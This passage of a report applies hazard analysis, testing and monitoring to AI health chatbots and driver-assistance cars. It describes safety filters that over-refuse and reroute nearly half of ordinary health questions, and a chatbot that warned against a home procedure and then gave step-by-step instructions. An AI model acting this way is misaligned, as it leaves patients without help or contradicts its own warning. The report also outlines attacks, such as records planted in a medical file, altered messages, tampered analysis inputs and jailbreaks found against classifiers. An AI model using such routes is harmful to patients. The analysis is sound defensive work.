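| Service's safety team | The assistant | Sets its instructions, switches it off | Complaints, reviews of conversations |
| Assistant | The patient's next step | Asks questions, advises on urgency | The patient's answers, his medical record |
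| Nurse on call | The patient's next step | Phones the patient, corrects the advice | Summaries from the assistant, what the patient tells her |
| Patient | His own care | Goes to hospital, rests, waits | How he feels |

Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience. In their sense, a controller needs only a goal and a way to influence what happens, so the assistant controls the patient even though he can ignore it. Every controller also has a process model, which is its picture of whatever it controls. The assistant's picture of the patient includes a headache and a fever but no stiff neck.

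### Four ways for advice to be unsafe

In the third step, analysts identify when each control action could lead to a hazard. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and all four can apply to the advice to seek emergency care.

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not advise emergency care when the patient needs it | H-1 |
| Given | It advises emergency care for a common cold | H-2 |
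| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | It asks twelve questions about a likely stroke before it advises emergency care | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It withdraws the advice when the patient objects, although he is still in danger | H-1 |

The fourth type applies only to actions that last for some time, such as braking. Advice counts as such an action if we treat it as something the assistant must maintain for the whole conversation. This matters because some chatbots give way when a patient insists.

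A complete entry names the controller, the type, the action, the circumstances and the hazard. The circumstances must be the real ones. "Does not advise emergency care when it takes meningitis for flu" is a poor entry because it includes one cause and may lead the analysts to overlook the others.

Reversing the first row gives the constraint that the assistant must advise emergency care whenever the patient needs it. Engineers can sometimes write such a constraint directly into ordinary software, but nobody knows how to make a language model meet it every time, so most of the work is finding out why the model might not.

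### From causes to constraints

The fourth step builds loss scenarios, which explain how the hazard could come about. In some scenarios, a controller takes an unsafe action. This may be because it has broken down, follows a bad rule, receives a bad instruction from another controller, or has an inaccurate model of the situation. In other scenarios, the controller acts correctly but its action has no effect.

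Because the man does not mention his neck, the assistant gets a wrong picture of his condition. If he reports all his symptoms but adds that his sister thinks it is only flu, the assistant may give her opinion too much weight, as ChatGPT Health sometimes did in borderline cases. Or the assistant may tell him to go to hospital, but he waits until morning because he thinks the advice is overcautious. An analysis limited to the model's answers would miss this last case, because the assistant did nothing unsafe and the patient still ended up in the same hazardous state.

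The security extension, STPA-Sec, keeps the first three steps and adds hostile causes to the fourth. For each scenario, analysts ask whether an adversary could introduce the flaw in the controller, or could inject, forge, alter, intercept or read the information passing in either direction. An attacker might plant a letter in the man's medical record saying that his headaches are harmless. Malicious software on his phone might delete the mention of a stiff neck from his message, or the advice to go to hospital from the reply.

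If the software deletes the mention of the stiff neck, the assistant receives the same message the forgetful man would have sent. It can't tell the two cases apart, so its designers need a response that works whatever the intent. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson therefore uses one definition for both hazards and security vulnerabilities. This is also practical, because designers know much more about their own system than about everyone who might attack it.

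| Cause | Constraint | Safeguard | Evidence needed | Whom it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man omits his stiff neck | Check for danger signs before advising rest | Set questions for each main complaint | A trial in which members of the public describe cases in their own words | Both kinds of user, but attackers only in part |
| His sister says it is only flu | Opinions must not lower the urgency | A second rating from the symptoms alone | The same cases with and without such remarks | Both |
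| He ignores the advice | Find out whether he is going to hospital | A call from the nurse | The share of these patients who reach hospital in time | Both |
| A planted letter calls his headaches harmless | Records must not rule out an emergency | A second rating without the record | Attacks by testers who know how the safeguard works | Both, at the cost of more false alarms |
| Software alters his message or the reply | Detect differences between what each side sent and received | The nurse reads back the symptoms and the advice | Altered conversations on real phones | Mainly attackers |
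| Someone asks for a poisonous dose | Do not help anyone harm another person | Refusal | Attacks, and real questions from worried families | Attackers, in conflict with patients' needs |

The set questions would help the forgetful man more than the victim of the malicious software, because the software could alter his answers too. A code based on a secret key wouldn't protect the message if the software changed it before the phone added the code. A call from the nurse is harder to falsify, and it also reaches the man who is still at home because he ignored the advice. But nurses can't call everyone, so the service would have to choose which cases justify a call.

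Ignoring the medical record altogether would be dangerous, because it might show that the man takes a drug that weakens his immune system. A better rule lets the record raise the urgency but not lower it. Then neither the planted letter nor a genuine note that a tired doctor put in the wrong file can make the case seem less urgent. But the rule also sends some people to hospital even though their records correctly explain their symptoms, which makes H-2 more likely.

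Refusals cause a sharper conflict. A mother whose son has just swallowed some tablets may ask how many are dangerous, and a poisoner would ask the same question. If a filter blocks the question and the conversation ends there, the service prevents H-3 but causes H-1. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives a similar example of an unsafe control action, in which a check on a model's output suppresses correct answers. Safeguards are controllers too, so analysts have to add them to the control structure and repeat the analysis.

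Repeating the analysis for the mother would produce another constraint. The assistant may withhold the number of tablets, but it must ask whether anyone has taken them and explain how to get emergency help, neither of which would help a poisoner. Identity checks need similar treatment, because a login that protects medical records could delay advice to someone having a stroke. The service could give emergency advice to anyone and ask for identification only before opening the record.

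### Why accident and threat ratings don't add up

STPA is a worst-case analysis and doesn't rank scenarios by how much effort they deserve. Engineers usually set these priorities with ratings, but they rate accidents and attacks on different scales.

| | Accidents | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would it be? | Severity of the injuries | Impact, which can include money and privacy as well as injuries |
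| What makes it more likely? | Exposure: how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter | Attack feasibility: how much time, skill, equipment and access an attacker needs |
| Could someone still prevent the harm? | Controllability by the driver or other road users | No separate rating |

A lookup table assigns each fault in a car an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, based on ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. Level D has the strictest development requirements, and faults below level A need only ordinary quality management. If each rating is at least 1, adding the three gives the same result as the table, with a total of 7 meaning level A, 8 meaning B, 9 meaning C and 10 meaning D.

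Suppose a fault makes a driver-assistance system brake hard on a wet bend, with a lorry close behind. Someone could die, so severity is 3, the maximum. Cars are rarely in that situation, so exposure is 2 out of 4. Neither driver can do much about it, so controllability is 3, the worst class. The total is 8, which gives level B.

An attacker by the road could make the car brake by projecting a picture of a pedestrian, as researchers did in 2020. He can wait for rain and a lorry, so the rarity of those conditions no longer lowers the risk. Raising exposure to 4 to account for him would bring the total to 10 and the level to D, but that would also mislead, because most cars will never encounter him. The stricter development that D requires might also do little to prevent the attack, since a car with perfectly reliable electronics could still brake for a picture.

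The threat scale suits the attacker better because it rates how hard the attack is, but it doesn't measure how often lorries follow closely by chance. Adding the two ratings would count the same injury twice, once as severity and once as impact. It would also combine a share of driving time with a measure of difficulty. An attack's difficulty doesn't show how often people will attempt it, since an easy attack may never happen if nobody wants to make it.

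If a carmaker knew that this hazard injured three people a year through faults and one through attacks, it could add the figures and expect four injuries a year. But no such figure exists for attacks of this kind, so it is safer to record the accident and threat ratings separately beside the hazard and derive requirements from each. A distance sensor that can tell a flat picture from a person might then meet both sets of requirements, provided it satisfies the stricter one wherever they differ. Above all, a low accident rating shouldn't offset a high threat rating.

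The triage service has the same problem. We can't use the number of patients who forget to mention a stiff neck to estimate how hard it is to plant a letter in a medical record.

### One safety case for both

The maker still has to persuade a regulator or a hospital that the safeguards are good enough. It does this with a safety case, an argument that covers a particular use in a defined setting. The setting matters because, as McDermid and colleagues point out, the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. Likewise, a safety case for patients who use the triage assistant at home would not cover nurses who use it in a clinic.

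A company could write one case about accidents and another about attacks, but each might look complete while a filter in the second left patients without help. It makes more sense to organise a single case by hazard. For H-1, the argument would need three supporting claims:

- Patients' ordinary mistakes rarely keep them from emergency care. Trials with the public and follow-up of real patients could support this.
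- An attacker would find it hard to keep patients from emergency care, and the service would notice attempts. Attack tests and reviews of altered conversations could support this.
- The safeguards behind each of the first two claims do not defeat the other. Tests of the filter with real patients' questions could support this.

The first two claims also depend on each other. A trial with patients tests only the software they used, so the claim about accidents relies on security measures that stop anyone from changing that software. The claim about attacks relies on human behaviour, for example on a nurse noticing that a patient's symptoms don't match the summary on her screen. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the IET, a British engineering institution, bases such a case on ten "pillars", including security and human factors. The IET says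 companies should consider the pillars together and examine how they interact.

A shared weakness can undermine several safeguards at once. Suppose the assistant misses 1 emergency in 100, and a second model that checks its advice also misses 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, both miss the same emergency only once in 10,000. But if the two are copies of one model, they may miss almost the same emergencies, and the combined rate could stay close to 1 in 100. An attacker who finds wording that gets past one copy can probably get past both. McDermid and colleagues ask whether engineers' long experience with such shared failures could help in judging the safeguards on general AI models, and that experience seems directly relevant here.

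The evidence about attacks and the evidence about patients' mistakes also go out of date at different speeds. A new jailbreak can invalidate the claim about attacks overnight, even though the product and the mistakes patients make haven't changed. An update to the model may invalidate both claims, so the company needs to decide in advance which changes require new tests.

### STPA applied to AI systems

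*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems, two of them medical. One is a Dutch system that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The other is a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes and acts without human approval. The third system generates images for artists. The researchers gathered information from developers and publications, then drew three control diagrams for each system, covering its development as well as its use.

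The method needed few changes. The researchers found three main kinds of unsafe action: malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and failures of communication. In the insulin system, the pump might release too little insulin. In the sepsis project, the data team might choose measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection, although the system is supposed to warn before a doctor suspects it. In all three projects, feedback between teams was missing, such as when one group built a model on data that another had collected earlier.

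The AI's position in the control structure also depended on the hospital's rules. If doctors may ignore the sepsis alert, it only informs them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the system controls the doctors, and a false alarm becomes more dangerous.

The study by Rismani and colleagues is useful evidence that STPA works on AI products, including the people involved. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than the alternatives, because they did not run another method on the same systems or check later which hazards occurred. Their three kinds of unsafe action include misuse but have no separate category for deliberate attacks. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causes of hazards that unstructured analysis may miss.

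### Language models as analysts

STPA produces a lot of repetitive text, so companies would like language models to write some of it. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) points out that the format suits these models because fixed phrases such as "not provided" and "stopped too soon" are easy to turn into questions.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reviews earlier tests, which had mixed results. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 suggested. Qi and colleagues tested four models on HAZOP and found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid.

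In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent test. They collected 3,000 hazard cases from carmakers' projects, all about a car that applies drive force when it shouldn't, and used 1,000 of them to test nine models, including GPT-5.5. The models were good at naming who was at risk but much worse at rating the risk. The best score for the integrity level was 0.261, where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones.

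Wu and colleagues conclude that models can write plausible accounts of hazards but can't yet rate them reliably. The accounts also seem weaker than this suggests, because the best score for matching the experts' chain of events was 0.200 out of 1.

The best score for controllability was 0.216, the lowest of the three ratings behind the integrity level. That is a serious weakness for any analysis of users, because controllability depends on what people can do in time. Across the nine models, asking for written reasoning raised the share of cases at levels A to C that the models wrongly put below level A from 14.9% to 41.0%. A team that trusted those ratings would have left out safety requirements that the experts considered necessary.

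All the cases concern one type of fault, so the scores may not apply to other hazards. The results still support using models to suggest hazards and people to rate them. But even suggestions can do harm if analysts see them too early. Siddique argues that engineers who begin with an AI draft spend most of their time checking what it contains and less looking for what it left out. If the draft for the triage service lists only software faults, a reviewer may correct every line without thinking of the reassuring sister.

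Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort, but this figure is assumed in a theoretical model, not measured. The mechanism is still plausible because it resembles the over-reliance that researchers have found among doctors. The proposed remedy, which takes little effort, is for analysts to finish their own list before asking the model what they have missed.

An analysis tool can also have an adversarial user. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. The hazards it finds include a report emailed with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Someone who altered the description of the triage service could make the tool overlook the medical record as a route for attack. The tool's report would still look complete, and the designers would build no safeguard there.

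### Cost, completeness and the analyst

STPA takes a lot of work. A service with four controllers and five actions each has 20 control actions, and checking each one for the four types of unsafe control action means answering 80 questions. If each question has to be answered for five kinds of patient, there are 400, before any analysis of causes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes cost as the method's main constraint.

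Leveson and Thomas disagree, writing that STPA has cost much less than traditional methods in comparisons and has found every scenario those methods found, plus many more. As its developers, they have a reason to favour it, and they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. Their stronger argument is that an analysis can start from a rough sketch of the system, when the design is still cheap to change. Before anyone had written software, the triage service could decide to let records raise the urgency but not lower it. Adding that rule later might mean rebuilding the assistant.

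Critics also doubt that any such analysis can be complete. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, which is plausible because an action can only be absent, present, badly timed or of the wrong length. But analysts can still miss a situation in which an action is unsafe, or one of the causes. Siddique points out that nobody can verify before release that an analysis has found every failure that could cause harm. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly answers this with a formal structure for scenarios, which is meant to help reviewers find gaps. Reviewers can use it to notice that nobody has considered the route from the medical record to the assistant, but they still have to think of the possible attacks themselves.

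*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticizes the security extension for overlooking some problems unrelated to safety. In the first step, analysts can partly address this by listing the exposure of private information as a loss. Another limitation is that asking whether someone could plant a letter doesn't reveal who would want to, or what access they would need. The team still needs a threat analysis to find that out, while STPA shows which attacks would matter to patients.

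The result also depends heavily on who does the analysis. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that finding unsafe control actions requires a deep understanding of the system. Thomas himself says, in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024), that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Siddique argues that this isn't a weakness of STPA alone, since experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for one system, and sees such disagreement as legitimate.

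That is a reason to choose a varied team rather than one ideal analyst. A triage nurse knows that patients play down chest pain, and a security tester knows how text gets into medical records. Someone who has used the assistant in a second language may think of mistakes that neither would expect.

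## How are these systems tested, and which safeguards work?

Designers need evidence that the finished system meets every constraint from its hazard analysis. For the triage service, they could ask members of the public to try it, use a program to simulate patients, test it on many rewordings of one case, or pay people to attack it (red teaming).

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
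|---|---|---|
| Trial with real users | How often people reach the right decision, with all their omissions and misunderstandings | Rare failures, attacks, and how people behave when they are really ill |
| Simulated users | Failures across thousands of long conversations, at low cost | How often real people would meet those failures |
| Perturbation test | Whether a change that shouldn't matter alters the answer | The effect of changes that nobody thought of making |
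| Red teaming | That an attack is possible, and roughly how much work it takes | That no attack is possible |

Only a trial with real users covers everything from the patient's first message to her decision. In the Oxford trial, neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how well real users would do. But such trials are small, and so slow that their results may describe outdated models, as Oxford's did. The participants only read about an illness, because it would be unethical to leave someone with real chest pain to a chatbot. With 600 answers per group, a trial can measure common mistakes but will probably miss one that happens once in 10,000 conversations.

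A program that plays a patient is good at finding failures because it can hold thousands of conversations overnight. Tests with scripted patients in MedPRESS showed that models give way under pressure, but didn't measure how often real patients apply it. Agrawal's team at Duke University collected 11,000 real health conversations across 21 specialties. Duke Today's *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice* (2026) reports that the questions were nothing like exam-style test prompts because they were emotional, leading or risky. Replaying real messages makes a test more realistic, but the recordings don't contain answers to new questions from the model being tested.

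In a perturbation test, researchers change something irrelevant and see whether the answer changes. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 60 low-risk medical questions, each written in 72 forms. The forms differed in language (English or Chinese), formality, opening, and whether the wording suggested that the person knew much about health. All five models gave less complete answers to people who seemed to know less. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so a test that checked only for false statements would have missed the problem. The gap was small, at 0.08 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and because the questions included no emergencies, the study can't show whether the missing details would have hurt anyone.

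In red teaming, by contrast, testers choose whatever input seems most likely to succeed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a prototype filter that 183 people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that worked on all ten forbidden questions, but the prototype refused many harmless requests. Anthropic then put a less restrictive version online for a week, and one participant found a universal jailbreak. The first test showed only that a universal jailbreak was hard for those people to find in the time they had.

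### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers put *n* questions to the triage service and get no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so with 95% confidence the failure rate is no higher than about

3/*n*.

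By the rule of three, if a system completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails.

For driving, the numbers are much larger because deaths per mile are so rare. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

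Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for a popular chatbot. An editorial, *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week. If each asked one question a week and 1 answer in 10,000 was dangerous, more than 23,000 people a week would receive a dangerous answer.

The rule also requires independent trials, which tests of medical AI rarely have. ChatGPT Health gave 128 responses to variants of four textbook emergencies and under-triaged none. If those responses were independent, the rule would suggest a failure rate of at most 2.3% (3/128). But if the chatbot's answer depends mainly on the illness, the test amounts to only four trials, and four trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

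The bound does not hold against an attacker, because it applies only to questions like the ones in the test, and an attacker looks for questions unlike them. If one phrasing in a million defeats the service, 30,000 random tests will miss it 97% of the time. More random tests would help very little. It is more useful to know how long skilled attackers took to get through, and whether the company noticed them trying.

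### Warnings that people hear and ignore

A disclaimer is the easiest safeguard to add. The best-known experiment on its effect dates from the era of Siri and Alexa. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people read questions about medicines aloud to four simulated voice assistants. Every assistant gave advice that could have been harmful. In half of the 128 trials, the assistant added that its information was not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor.

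Participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 54 trials (42%). They chose to contact a health professional in 23 trials, 19 of them after a disclaimer. That choice rose from about 6% of trials without a disclaimer to 30% of trials with one. This is a large effect, but participants in the other 45 of the 64 warned trials planned to do something else. Some participants found the warning obvious, and one thought the company was using it to protect itself. Several expected to stop taking it seriously if they heard it every time. The experiment measured only first impressions and stated intentions, so the effect on regular users is probably smaller.

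A later survey found no consistent benefit from disclaimers. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Depending on the reply, between 50% and 89% said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and about 41% to 88% when there wasn't. The survey can't isolate the effect of disclaimers, because the replies also differed in accuracy and tone. For example, the reply that led 89% to want a second opinion called heartburn "never dangerous", which may have alarmed people more than the disclaimer did. The survey shows more clearly that readers can't be relied on to spot bad advice. More than a third thought it accurate to blame a headache with disturbed vision on eye strain or dehydration.

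Disclaimers may tell users what they already know. *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 67.9% of people who used ChatGPT for health information were sceptical of its answers, yet 31% of respondents had changed their medication because of them. They may have had no doctor to ask, in which case a reminder to see one would not have helped.

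A chatbot can also give a warning along with the advice it warns against. Duke University School of Medicine describes a user who asked how to perform a medical procedure at home. The chatbot said that only professionals should do it, then gave step-by-step instructions. A disclaimer that names the danger and the next step, such as calling an ambulance for chest pain, seems more promising than a general one, but neither experiment tested this properly.

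### Asking, repeating back and instructing

Asking users for missing symptoms addresses the cause of many bad answers, which a warning does not. The best evidence for this approach is still the German trial in which advice from Ada, the app with structured questions, improved people's decisions while ChatGPT's did not. But the participants didn't answer Ada's questions themselves, so the triage service would need a trial in which patients do.

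If the assistant repeats the question back, the user might also notice an omission. Bickmore and colleagues had the assistant restate the question correctly in half of their trials and garble it in the other half. Participants accepted the harmful advice 33 times after a correct restatement and 21 times after a garbled one. People who heard a garbled version apparently realized that something had gone wrong. But a correct version made them trust bad advice more, although an assistant can understand a question and still answer it wrongly. A summary of the man's headache and fever would help only if it prompted him to add his stiff neck, so it should probably end by asking about specific danger signs.

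Developers can also change a model's standing instructions, which costs almost nothing.

- In the experiment with invented medical terms by Omar and colleagues, a one-line reminder that the information might be wrong cut the errors nearly in half, according to The Independent's *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to repeating false medical information, experts warn*.
- Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, told ten models to reason as experienced people do in uncertain situations: recognise the pattern, then imagine how the chosen action would turn out. Accuracy on 45 real patients' questions rose from 63.3% to 67.6%.
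- Xu and colleagues told models to keep the medical content the same however the user writes. This reduced the loss of information by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen.

These gains are real but partial. Most of the improvement Kopka and Feufel measured came from cases that needed no doctor, where accuracy rose from 13.4% to 29.8%. Only two of their 45 cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about fatal mistakes. An instruction that helps with accidental errors is also weak protection against an attacker, who can write conflicting instructions.

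There is little evidence that teaching users to give fuller descriptions works. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, asks whether Britain's National Health Service should do the teaching, since patients will use chatbots anyway, but points out that training people to use commercial products isn't its role. The nearest evidence comes from the physicians in Pakistan, who followed wrong advice despite 20 hours of AI training. Patients would get far less training and would have to remember it while ill.

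Clinician review could catch some mistakes that patients can't, but it is limited by scale and by reviewers' attention. At two minutes each, checking the 40 million health questions that ChatGPT receives every day would take about 167,000 clinicians working eight-hour shifts. They would spend most of their time approving sound answers, and people doing that kind of work stop noticing errors. A hospital service with a few hundred patients a day could manage review, especially if it sent nurses only the cases where two separate assessments disagreed. The nurses should record their own view before they see the model's, so that its answer doesn't sway them.

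### Filters and the people they block

Input and output filters are meant mainly to stop people who want help hurting someone, and they can work well. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested theirs with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The filters cut the jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

That small rise was an average over all kinds of requests, and health questions may fare much worse. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that detects requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and passes them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested the model once on each of 500 questions from a public collection of health searches. Fable 5 answered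 236 in full. The filter rerouted 243 before any answer appeared and cut off another 21 partway through.

| Topic of the question | Rerouted to the other model |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 (88.9%) |
| Pregnancy and reproduction | 23 of 29 (79.3%) |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 (68.0%) |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 (26.3%) |
| All 500 questions | 243 of 500 (48.6%) |

The filter rerouted nearly all questions containing words such as "cancer" and "survive", but only 1 of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment. A question about whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips triggered the filter, but the same question about high blood pressure did not. The filter probably reacted to vocabulary that medicine shares with dangerous biology, although the study can't separate the effects of a question's wording and its topic.

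Adiniaev and colleagues didn't record whether Opus 4.8 went on to answer, so the 48.6% is not a refusal rate, and Opus may have answered most of the questions well. The figure also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 5%, which covers whole sessions on every subject. The 21 interrupted answers (only 4.2% of the total) are more worrying, because someone who reads half an answer may miss the exception that applies to them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 95 of the 500 questions outright, but Fable 5 rerouted only 25 of those, so the two systems evidently treat largely different health questions as dangerous.

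These results are for a version that was available for four days. Anthropic suspended access on 12 June after a US government directive and restored it on 1 July with an extra filter, trained in response to a reported bypass of the cybersecurity safeguards. The company said the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine tasks. The earlier version's filter was strict enough to stop half of these health questions, but it still let through an attack in cybersecurity.

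### How rare attackers make blocking expensive

Filters block so many ordinary users because attackers are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 ordinary health questions a day, and that 100 poisoners each make up to five attempts to get a lethal dose. A loose filter misses 5% of the poisoners' attempts and blocks 1% of ordinary questions. A strict one misses 1% of attempts and blocks 5% of ordinary questions. The company could instead keep the loose filter and add a second check that reads the whole conversation. Of the messages the filter stopped, this check releases nine in ten ordinary questions, but also one in twenty of the poisoners' attempts.

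| Safeguard | Poisoners who get through | Ordinary questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | 23 | 10,000 |
| Strict filter | 5 | 50,000 |
| Loose filter and second check | 40 | 1,000 |

Replacing the loose filter with the strict one stops 18 more poisoners and blocks 40,000 more ordinary questions a day. If one in 1,000 of the people blocked then delays urgent care, that makes 40 delays a day. This trade-off looks poor if the filter is withholding a fact that a poisoner can find in a library. It could be worthwhile if the filter is withholding help with making a pathogen that might kill thousands, which is the kind of request Anthropic's filter was built to stop, so a single threshold for all biological vocabulary can't suit both cases.

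The harm from blocking a question also depends on what happens next. The mother who asks how many tablets are dangerous loses little if the refusal still leads her to emergency help. Companies could measure how many blocked users reach the help they need, which matters more than the number of refusals.

### Watching the driver

In cars with driver assistance, the main safeguard is the attention monitor. Older monitors sense force on the steering wheel, while newer ones use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. In 2022, AAA, the American motoring organisation, tested both kinds with drivers who pretended to be inattentive on a motorway. The camera systems warned drivers about 50 seconds sooner on average than the steering-wheel systems, and a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre and a half in that time.

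In March 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published ratings of the safeguards in 14 driver-assistance systems. It looked for monitoring of both the driver's eyes and hands, alerts that escalate quickly, and a lockout that keeps a driver who ignores them from using the system again on the same trip. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including both of Tesla's. The ratings cover only the design of the safeguards and don't show that cars with better scores crash less.

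Drivers also adapt to whatever the monitor measures. In another IIHS study from 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles using it. They set off 3,858 attention warnings and usually silenced them within seconds by nudging the wheel. As the weeks passed, they let fewer warnings escalate but spent more time looking away from the road or with both hands off the wheel, so the drop in escalated warnings did not mean they were paying more attention. They had learned when they would have to respond and did other things in between.

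Eye-tracking cameras can detect when a driver looks away, but a driver can look at a hazard and still not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the car then failed to react to an object in its path, 21 people (28%) hit it. Many had seen the object but expected the car to deal with it. A camera can't detect that expectation, so driver monitoring needs to be combined with a design that keeps the driver involved, for example by letting her steer without switching the system off.

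Lockouts seem more likely to work against persistent inattention, because they stop drivers from continuing to misuse the system. However, there is little evidence of their effect on crashes. In a 2022 IIHS survey, about 40% of people who used Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise said the system had locked them out. Yet 53% of Super Cruise users and 42% of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving. Crash figures since Tesla's recall can't isolate the effect of its one-week suspension, because other changes came with it.

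Some drivers deliberately try to fool the monitor. In 2018 NHTSA ordered a company to stop selling the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that clipped to the steering wheel and imitated a hand. Camera monitoring defeats that device, but makers should still test each new monitor by paying people to try to fool it, as well as by observing ordinary drivers as they get bored.

### Reporting harm after release

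Tests before release will miss some failures, so makers also need to learn from accidents. Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was on within 30 seconds of impact. Investigators can then ask for data from the car, such as the accelerator record in the Katy crash. The reports omit many minor crashes and the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, but they are enough to start an investigation.

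Chatbot advice has no equivalent reporting rule. American makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries, but general chatbots don't usually count as devices. *The invisible risks of AI-generated health information*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Health*, argues that harm from chatbot advice is hidden from the doctors, researchers and regulators who could correct it. Its main example is the man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide. Digital Trends reports as fact that ChatGPT told him to do so, but his doctors could never confirm this.

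According to Independent en Español's *Revelan la aterradora razón por la que pedir consejos de salud*, the paper proposes that companies let users retrieve their health conversations and share them with doctors, and that they build ways to flag, report and investigate harmful advice. It also proposes that legislators consider holding the companies to the kind of malpractice liability that doctors face. Kaicheng Yang, one of the paper's authors, doesn't expect companies to act on their own, because doing so conflicts with their interest in making money, and he wants independent monitoring.

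Access to conversations is the easiest of these to provide, and many chatbots already keep a history that users can open. It helps only if the patient has kept the conversation and thinks to mention it. Doctors could ask patients about chatbot use as they ask about medicines, which would also fill gaps in records like those in the Danish study. A reporting channel would catch more cases, but most people misled by a chatbot don't realise it, so patient reports alone would still miss many.

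Malpractice liability would give companies a reason to look for harm. It might also encourage them to block more questions, since an injured patient can sue over a bad answer more easily than over a missing one. Outside monitoring avoids that incentive but raises a privacy problem, because monitors would have to read what people say about their illnesses. DeVerna and colleagues warn that such data can leak or be sold. Independent reviewers could work on samples with names removed, under the same rules as researchers who use hospital records.

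Without such a system, nobody can tell how much harm chatbots do. A review from October 2026, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found no direct evidence of how often wrong AI advice leads to delayed treatment, misused medicines or death. Another review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, says governments still have to decide who checks this advice, how people can report and correct harmful information, and who is liable for it.

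Incomplete reporting can still be useful. Suppose that 23,000 people a week receive a dangerous answer, that 1 in 100 of them comes to harm, and that 1 in 10 of those cases reaches a register. The register would receive about 23 reports a week, or 1,200 a year. If 300 of those reports concerned asthma, the company would know to test its asthma answers next, even though the register couldn't measure the failure rate.
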